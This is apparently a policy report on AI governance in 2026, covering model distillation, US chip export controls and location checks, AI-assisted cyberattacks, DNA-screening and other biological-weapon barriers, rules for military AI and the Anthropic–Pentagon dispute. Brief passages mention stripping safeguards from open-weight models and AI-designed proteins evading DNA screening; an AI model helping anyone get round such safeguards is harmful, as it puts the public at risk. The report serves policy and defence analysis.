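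Developers therefore rely mainly on prevention. They can verify who their customers are, limit how fast an account can send requests, look for many accounts sending similar ones, and show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers. A government can help by collecting reports of suspicious accounts from competing companies, so that a network banned by one cannot simply move to the next. These measures will not stop distillation completely while anyone with a credit card can use the best models.

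### How chip controls work

Chips are easier to control because few companies can make the best ones. US export controls restrict them in three ways.

An **item list** describes the goods that need a licence, mostly by performance. It covers chips of any brand, but makers can design chips just below the limit, as Nvidia did for China more than once. Officials can also relax the terms without changing the list. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, since 15 January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must have the chips tested in the United States, guard against remote use and certify that American customers have enough supply.

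An **end-user list** names companies and organisations that need a licence even for goods others can buy freely. A listed company can get around this by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the US government extended the controls to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register. In exchange, China suspended its worldwide export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. A government that wants durable security rules should be wary of trading them away like this, though the deal also shows that China has strong export controls of its own.

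An **end-use rule** restricts a sale based on what the buyer will do with the goods. It can cover buyers who aren't on any list, but the seller has to find out what the buyer plans to do, and buyers can lie.

The United States also looks at where a company has its headquarters. Since 2023, advanced chips for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary have needed a licence wherever the subsidiary is. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed this, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Until November 2026, though, the same subsidiary could rent time on chips that a Malaysian or Singaporean company owned.

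### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. It covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It works like this:

1. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide such companies with a significant amount of computing power. Officials decide each application case by case.
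2. If a data centre starts serving such companies after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.
3. Data centres that were already providing the service have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
4. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.
5. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the government sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

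Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work together as one. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 760 chips would take about ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which several US state laws start to apply.

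The limit is therefore strict for companies training a frontier model. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. Splitting the chips this way would be awkward for one large training run, in which chips constantly exchange data, but the chips would be useful for smaller experiments and serving customers.

The rule has a stronger legal basis than the June order restricting access to Anthropic's models, because it applies to chips, which do cross a border. The export regulations already treat a later change in how the chips are used as a kind of transfer. The rule is weakest when applied to data centres that were lawfully serving Chinese customers before November, since their use of the chips hasn't changed. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of such arrangements "contestable". This may be why the rule threatens those operators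 with losing future chips.

Enforcement depends heavily on other governments. The rule warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia acted before the rule, announcing in July 2025 that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. Any country with large data centres could require the same permits, inspect the data centres and make operators record who rents their chips. In return, it could ask Washington for faster licences.

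#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The same document formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for close allies, a near-total ban for countries under arms embargoes, and caps on chip purchases for most others. It also controlled closed model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

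After the repeal, the United States controls chips more tightly than weights. The item list no longer has a specific entry for weights, so a developer does not need a licence merely because it is sending a very capable closed model abroad. The government can still use a letter to a single company, as it did in June.

The repeal may also weaken investment review, because CFIUS relies largely on the export control lists to decide whether a minority stake involves "critical technologies". CFIUS can review a stake on other grounds, such as the company's sensitive data on more than a million people, but a listing for weights would have been simpler.

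### The defence bill in Congress

Congress may soon write stricter chip controls into law. As of 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three chip measures, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the previous defence bill.

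Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the three measures:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The act also covers remote use of chips in foreign data centres.
- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
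- **The MATCH Act** would restrict chipmaking machines from suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned servicing outright.

A statute would make it harder for a president to offer Blackwell chips as part of a trade deal. But it would be slower to change if the limits were badly chosen, a real risk when chip designs change every year or two. China objected in July. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the plan to put the measures in the defence bill a new escalation.

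### Finding out where a chip is

A ban on shipping chips to China is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are after the first sale. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore and the chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the reply would take at least about 38 milliseconds.

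A smuggler can delay the signal but cannot speed it up, so the test is hard to fool as long as the key stays secret. Someone who extracted the key could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip ran in Shanghai. Disconnecting the chip is easier. The government would then know that the chip was missing but not where it had gone, so inspectors would still have to visit.

Nvidia has a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it and that it can support US government audits. Such a company requirement is quicker than waiting for a law, but Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be reporting.

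Visits can reveal a lot even when inspectors do not see everything. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive told senators that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at some of the boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China, which the company denies.

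Location checks would not catch a Chinese company renting chips that have never left Malaysia. To detect this, the data centre operator has to know who its customers are and who owns them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the November rule requires data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from the restricted countries.

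### Do the controls work?

The best Chinese models are still some months behind the leading American ones. Chip controls could explain this, but so could less money or a later start. The lag is also a poor guide to computing power if Chinese developers are shortening it through distillation.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. His statement is good evidence that the controls were an obstacle, but it does not show how much they slowed DeepSeek down.

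Smuggling shows that the export controls can be evaded and that Chinese buyers badly want the restricted chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. The number smuggled is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Ten thousand chips would be a nuisance, but 140,000 would be enough for a very large training cluster. Even so, smuggled chips cost more, come without the maker's support and are harder to gather in one place.

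Chinese companies have built strong open-weight models close to the frontier despite U.S. chip controls, which is the best evidence against expecting too much from those controls. Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2, for example, came out more than three years after the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022. The controls may still limit how many customers these companies can serve and how many experiments they can run, which comparing individual models does not measure.

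This evidence suggests that controls delay Chinese developers by months, perhaps longer if the November rule stops them from renting large numbers of chips abroad. American labs could use that time to move closer to level 5.

#### The argument about substitutes

Critics of the controls, with Huang long among the most prominent, argue that they help China build its own chip industry. When Nvidia cannot sell a chip there, Huawei may get the order and can spend the money on better designs. Chinese programmers also learn to write software for Huawei's chips. In ten years, the United States could face a strong competitor and no longer have any chips that China needs.

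Defenders of export controls usually reply that China wanted to replace foreign chips anyway. It made self-sufficiency a national goal in its "Made in China 2025" plan, seven years before the first AI chip controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed them to have. Selling China more chips would probably not have persuaded it to give up that goal.

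China's harder problem is manufacturing. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, so Chinese factories have to use older equipment, which makes top-quality chips slow and expensive to produce. Controls on chips therefore work much better alongside controls on the machines that make them. If China could buy the machines freely, a ban on chips would mostly give Huawei a protected market. The MATCH Act addresses this, but it needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose sales. Faisal reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

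Much also depends on how fast AI advances. If the next three years are decisive, delaying China now is probably worth strengthening Huawei later. If AI develops over decades, the United States could give up a large market and much of its influence over Chinese technology for a lead that disappears before it matters.

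## Defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons

Release rules, secure laboratories and chip controls all delay attackers' access to the best models, but they do nothing about the capable open-weight models that anyone can already download. So a government has to assume that attackers have models only months behind the best, and it needs defences that work even against such attackers.

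Attack software is just as hard to recall. GitHub, a code-sharing site, stopped hosting one widely abused hacking tool on 8 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), a count between June and late November found 8,427 publicly visible control panels for the tool, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, but removing the original clearly didn't stop new copies from appearing.

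### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Attackers are using agent software designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents are quick, thorough and inexpensive to run. But they exploit familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks standard good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The agents are also easy to detect for now, because they generate a lot of suspicious activity.

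Japan has published unusually detailed figures on unauthorised access. Its privacy regulator received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received 830 of those 2,094 reports in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

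The totals cover every kind of unauthorised access, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of AI. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. One break-in at a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers. On the other hand, the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true number of breaches is probably higher.

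The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world since at least October. It named no victims and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" incidents, but did not distinguish attempts from successful break-ins.

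Two company reports cited by The Hacker News illustrate the speed and scale of these attacks. CrowdStrike, a security firm, described an October campaign against more than 200 organisations in which the attackers planted malware at nine. A success rate below 5% can still be worthwhile when each attempt costs so little. Microsoft found that in several attacks a Chinese state-aligned group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

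On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two frontier models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This doesn't contradict the calmer message of 24 November, which described attacks that were happening with cheaper models. If open-weight models match these two within a few months, organisations have about that long to prepare.

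### What the June order does for defence

Half of President Trump's June 2026 order is about defence. It mainly covers government networks, a clearinghouse for software flaws, help for infrastructure operators, and criminal enforcement.

#### Government networks

The order gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue binding operational directives, which are instructions that civilian federal agencies must follow. The department's authority to issue them comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. That authority doesn't cover private companies, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies protect their own networks.

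Eight days after the order, CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which tells agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and leave minor ones for later. CyberScoop lists four criteria:

- the affected system is exposed to the public internet;
- attackers can fully automate the attack;
- a successful attack gives control of the system;
- there is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

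Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, which is possible only if a fix exists. Inside Privacy reports that CISA cited AI as a reason for the change, because AI increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time before attackers use them.

The directive also affects some private companies through government purchasing. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made matching rules mandatory from 7 December. A cloud company that improves its procedures to keep its federal customers will probably protect its other customers too.

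#### The clearinghouse

The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which to fix first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

Coordination is useful because many organisations now use similar models to search the same software and find the same flaws. Without a filter, the volunteers who maintain an open-source project may receive 50 reports of one bug. In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a tool that identifies duplicates and helps confirm reports, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

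Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix software flaws. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts asked from the start whether it could get flaws repaired as well as found. By late May, maintainers had patched few of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, so the doubt is justified. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Paying maintainers to write fixes would probably achieve more than adding another scanner.

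A central list of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for spies. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the initiative from day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

#### Help for hospitals, banks and utilities

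CISA must also make security tools easier to get for state and local governments and for organisations that run essential services, such as small utilities, community banks and hospitals in rural areas. Where appropriate, this help includes access to the most capable models. But the order provides no new money. The White House budget office is to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and the order expands a hiring programme for federal cybersecurity specialists.

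A small hospital may have nobody who can act on a list of 200 flaws. It would benefit more from a shared service that monitors its network and installs updates. A country without leading AI developers could also afford to run one such service for all its municipalities and hospitals. A shared service would fit well in the package of emergency measures that Japan's government promised at the end of October.

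#### Criminal enforcement

The order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud and wire fraud, and on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Britain has a similar law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990. These statutes apply whatever tool the intruder uses, so neither country needs a separate offence for hacking with AI. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect the Justice Department to bring cases.

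Prosecution can deter domestic criminals and companies that resell stolen access to models, but it has little effect on state hackers who stay in their own country. Broad computer-crime laws can also deter honest researchers who look for security flaws without permission, so prosecutors should publish a clear policy of not charging them, as the US Justice Department did in 2022.

### What a 30-day head start buys

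The order's other defensive idea is to give trusted partners early access to models, but it sets no length for this period of exclusive access. For GPT-5.6, the period lasted 12 days in June and July.

Suppose the partners get 30 days. In the table below, the first two durations are invented. The third, a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, comes from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

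| Step | Days needed | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm a flaw | 7 | 7 |
| Write and test a fix | 14 | 21 |
| Reach the median time for installing it | 43 | 64 |

When the public gets the model on day 30, the fix has been available for only nine days. The typical organisation installs it on day 64, more than a month after the release. A federal agency that meets CISA's three-day deadline finishes on day 24. A month's head start is therefore enough for organisations that can install fixes within days, but far too short for most others.

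The median may even understate the organisations' delay in fixing flaws, since it probably leaves out those that were never fixed. The organisations in the study had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI did not cause the delay, but the additional flaws it finds will probably lengthen it. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, which increases the danger for anyone who installs it late.

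Doubling the head start would help, but it would also keep a useful product off the market for longer. It may be better to choose the partners carefully. A cloud provider that patches its own servers protects thousands of customers at once, without any work on their part. Software makers, open-source maintainers and cloud providers should therefore be chosen before individual hospitals or banks.

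### Europe's rules for private networks

The EU can compel many private operators that an American directive can't bind. Its NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large organisations in fields such as energy, transport, health and digital services to manage cyber risks. They must send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

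The Cyber Resilience Act deals with the products themselves. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report any flaw that attackers are actively using, and from December 2027 they must also provide security updates. These updates matter more as AI finds more flaws, because customers depend on manufacturers to write the fixes.

Legal duties don't guarantee secure networks. Martin reports that attackers breached the European Commission itself in October, reportedly using one of the new AI tools. Still, a country doesn't need an AI industry to copy the European approach, which covers the private hospitals and power companies that a government most needs to protect.

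### Where a biological plot can be stopped

None of the June order's provisions deals with biological weapons. Prevention matters more for biological attacks than for cyberattacks because recovery is much slower. A software company can send a fix to its customers in a day, but the first emergency approval of a Covid-19 vaccine came almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

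Someone planning a biological attack needs knowledge, materials and a working laboratory, and any release must then go unnoticed long enough to spread. A government can set up barriers at each stage. Their legal status varies widely:

| Barrier | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safeguards | Voluntary federally; California requires published risk plans | Voluntary | Law for the largest general-purpose models |
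| Screening of DNA orders | Funding condition, under revision since 2025 | Voluntary guidance from 2024 | Commission proposed a law in December 2025 |
| Control of pathogens | Law | Law | Mostly national laws |
| Disease surveillance | State reporting laws and federal programmes | Law requires reports of listed diseases | Law requires countries to alert each other |
| Protective stocks | Law creates a stockpile; officials choose the contents | Government policy | Joint and national stocks |

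**Safeguards** are filters and training that stop a model from giving dangerous help. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter ones to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar steps that July. Users can strip such safeguards from an open-weight model, but a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this second approach in 2025 on small models, which resisted substantial retraining on the missing subject but could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

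In **screening**, a supplier of synthetic DNA compares a laboratory's order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks that the laboratory has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of an industry group founded in 2009 screen orders voluntarily and say they represent about 80% of the market.

The checks have failed in tests. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that suppliers should have stopped, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. In 2025, a Microsoft team reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of harmful proteins could get past screening software. The team and the software makers then developed an update that caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Screening is worth having, but it needs regular testing and updates.

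Voluntary screening also puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers. The 2024 US framework applies only to researchers with federal funding, and even that requirement is uncertain. In May 2025, President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for suppliers.

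A screening law should also cover makers of desktop DNA synthesisers, because a laboratory that owns one orders less DNA from suppliers. A country without a DNA synthesis industry can require its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. If enough countries did this, suppliers that don't screen would lose much of their market.

**Pathogen laws** are older and stronger. Under a US law of 2002, laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins must register with the government, and their staff must pass FBI checks. Making a biological weapon can carry a life sentence. Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires laboratories to tell the Home Office which listed pathogens they hold, and police can demand better security. These laws mainly protect existing stocks and were not designed to cover genetic material ordered by post, which is why screening those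 orders has become so important.

**Surveillance** means finding an outbreak early, through doctors' reports, hospital tests and the genetic sequencing of sewage. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier lets the response begin when there are about one seventh as many infections. EU law requires member countries to alert one another to serious cross-border health threats within 24 hours. The World Health Organization's rules contain a similar duty, but the United States left the organisation in January 2026, which makes early warnings harder to share.

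**Protective equipment** works even against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet. Suppose a country has ten million workers who must keep supplying water, food and electricity. Giving each of them two disposable masks a day for six months would take about 3.6 billion masks. Giving each of them one reusable respirator instead would cost $300 million at an assumed $30 apiece, plus spare filters. Stockpiling this equipment would be a good hedge even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon, because natural pandemics will still occur.

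### How much AI helps an untrained person

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to conflict. In one, the research non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they attempted harmless versions of techniques used in virus research. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

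The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI slightly reducing beginners' chances of success or more than doubling them.

The other study, by Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested novices on computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

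Sceptics think the laboratory trial is the better guide, because making a biological weapon requires manual skill that people learn slowly and usually from others. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with ample money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, which gives this view some support.

Those who are more worried reply that both studies used models now more than a year old, and that a determined attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks. They add that a trained biologist may be more dangerous than a novice, because the biologist already has the manual skills and may lack only specialised knowledge, which is where AI helped most in the computer tests.

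The two results are compatible, since models can greatly improve people's answers without helping much with their laboratory work. They don't show that the best models of December 2026 are safe in a beginner's hands, because neither study used them. A government could reduce this uncertainty by funding a new hands-on trial for each major generation of models, with one group of participants who already have laboratory training.

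## Setting rules for AI in government and the armed forces

A government can change how its own staff use AI without passing a law, because it employs them, signs the software contracts and can tell every agency to stop using a product on the same day. It usually needs a statute to change how private hospitals or banks use AI. Government use also deserves special care because people can't switch to a different tax office, and an army's mistakes can kill people.

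### A procedure for any agency

An agency can set its rules in five steps:

1. List every use of AI, including features that come inside other software, such as automatic summaries in an email program.
2. Sort the uses by how much harm an error would do and how easily someone could undo it.
3. Set conditions for each class before staff start using the system.
4. Name one official who answers for each use and has the authority to stop it.
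5. Keep a way out, either a second supplier or enough trained people to do the work by hand.

The second step applies to uses, not models, because the same model can be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. The classes might look like this:

| Harm from an error | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Summarising public comments | Staff check a sample |
| Serious | Flagging benefit claims as possible fraud | Tests on past cases, a decision by a person, a right of appeal |
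| Deadly or irreversible | Helping to choose military targets | Realistic trials, senior approval, constant supervision, a way to stop the system |
| Unacceptable at any accuracy | Ordering a nuclear launch | Prohibited |

The fifth step costs money every year and is tempting to cut. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to handle 10,000 claims a week and keeps enough staff to process 2,000 a week by hand. If it lost the model for 18 days, as Fable 5's customers did in June, it would have a backlog of more than 20,000 claims.

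### American and Canadian rules for civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the AI rules for most federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires them to appoint chief AI officers and, with some exceptions, to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. The strictest conditions cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, make sure people can intervene and offer those affected a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to meet these conditions. An agency that can't meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

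The waiver is a weak point because the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether to exempt it from the rules. The phrase "principal basis" is also open to dispute. If officials follow an AI ranking nine times out of ten, the agency might still call it one input among several.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers AI purchases. Agencies should avoid contracts that make it hard to move their data to another supplier, and a vendor needs explicit consent to train its commercial models on non-public government data. In December 2025 OMB added contract requirements on truthfulness and neutrality to carry out Trump's ban on ideologically biased models.

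Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2020, requires a department to score a planned system using a questionnaire and publish the result. The score places the system at one of four levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Good safeguards can lower the score. For example, strong safeguards would move a system that starts at 55% of the maximum from level three to level two, where it may make decisions without a person.

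Outsiders can check a published score more easily than an agency's opinion about what counts as high-impact. But the Canadian directive covers only administrative decisions about people and businesses, while the American rules also cover uses such as controlling equipment. Neither country applies these rules to its national security systems, so the armed forces need rules of their own.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions

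Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the forces receive them. But the directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it exempts some defensive systems from these reviews.

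Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. Its 2024 defence rules make named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI in their parts of the ministry.

The policy on nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar promises that year. Congress wrote the principle into the annual defence law passed in December 2024, but only as a statement of policy. American and Chinese leaders have also discussed human control of military decisions. None of this stops an AI system from influencing the warnings a president sees. With minutes to decide, the president could hardly check whether the system had misread a radar signal, so the rule needs to cover warning systems as well as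 launch orders.

In 2026 the Pentagon put more emphasis on speed. A January strategy from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for the armed forces to get the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon also planned an Autonomous Warfare Command. It could build up expertise that is now scattered, but its success would depend on getting autonomous weapons into use, so the officials who test those weapons should work outside the command. American forces have confirmed using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026).

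#### Should the limits be tighter?

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants countries to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. One reason is that a high accuracy rate can be misleading. Suppose a drone swarm scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It recognises 99% of the military vehicles and mistakes 1% of the civilian ones for military. It will mark 99 of each as targets. An officer with an hour to review all 198 would have about 18 seconds for each, so having a person approve the targets would not help much unless that person had time to think.

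Supporters of limits also worry that it may be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer is to blame for an unlawful killing. And two automated forces could escalate a clash before either government understood what had started it.

Opponents of limits on autonomous weapons answer that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. Ships have relied on automatic defences against missiles for decades because people react too slowly. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which gives both sides a strong reason to let the drone finish its attack alone. Limits are also hard to verify, because a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

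The case for limiting the military use of AI is strongest where civilians are present and weakest for shooting down missiles at sea. A government could therefore set limits by place and target without restricting its missile defences.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The most important test of military purchasing began as a disagreement over two clauses. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance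 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a use.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of Claude, and in January Hegseth ordered similar wording for every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The surveillance concern is serious because American agencies can already buy some personal data without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into profiles of millions of people.

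Pentagon officials objected to giving a private company a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. The Pentagon could have avoided that problem by buying a different model, though no commander would want to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation.

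The dispute came to a head in ten days:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he will designate it a supply chain risk or may use the Defense Production Act to compel it |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses publicly |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company |
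| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here" |
| 5 March | The Pentagon tells its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic applied to far more than weapons work. Under it, a company that made army boots could not have used Claude for its payroll. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

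### Could the Defense Production Act force a change?

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether the government could force a developer to change a model. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept orders that are necessary or appropriate for national defence, and to fill them before its other orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary military supplies. The Commerce Department's regulations generally require a company to accept a priority order for something it normally sells. The company may refuse if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply.

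The Act fits best when the government wants an existing model sooner. If a developer has too little computing power to serve everyone, a priority order could put the Pentagon ahead of commercial customers.

Removing Anthropic's two prohibitions would have been harder to justify. The Pentagon could have argued that it wanted software Anthropic already sold, unchanged. Anthropic could have answered that the prohibitions were part of its regular terms, since they had applied to military customers from the start. The government might then have argued that these terms were not fixed, since Anthropic had already loosened them for the Pentagon. A court could reasonably have ruled either way.

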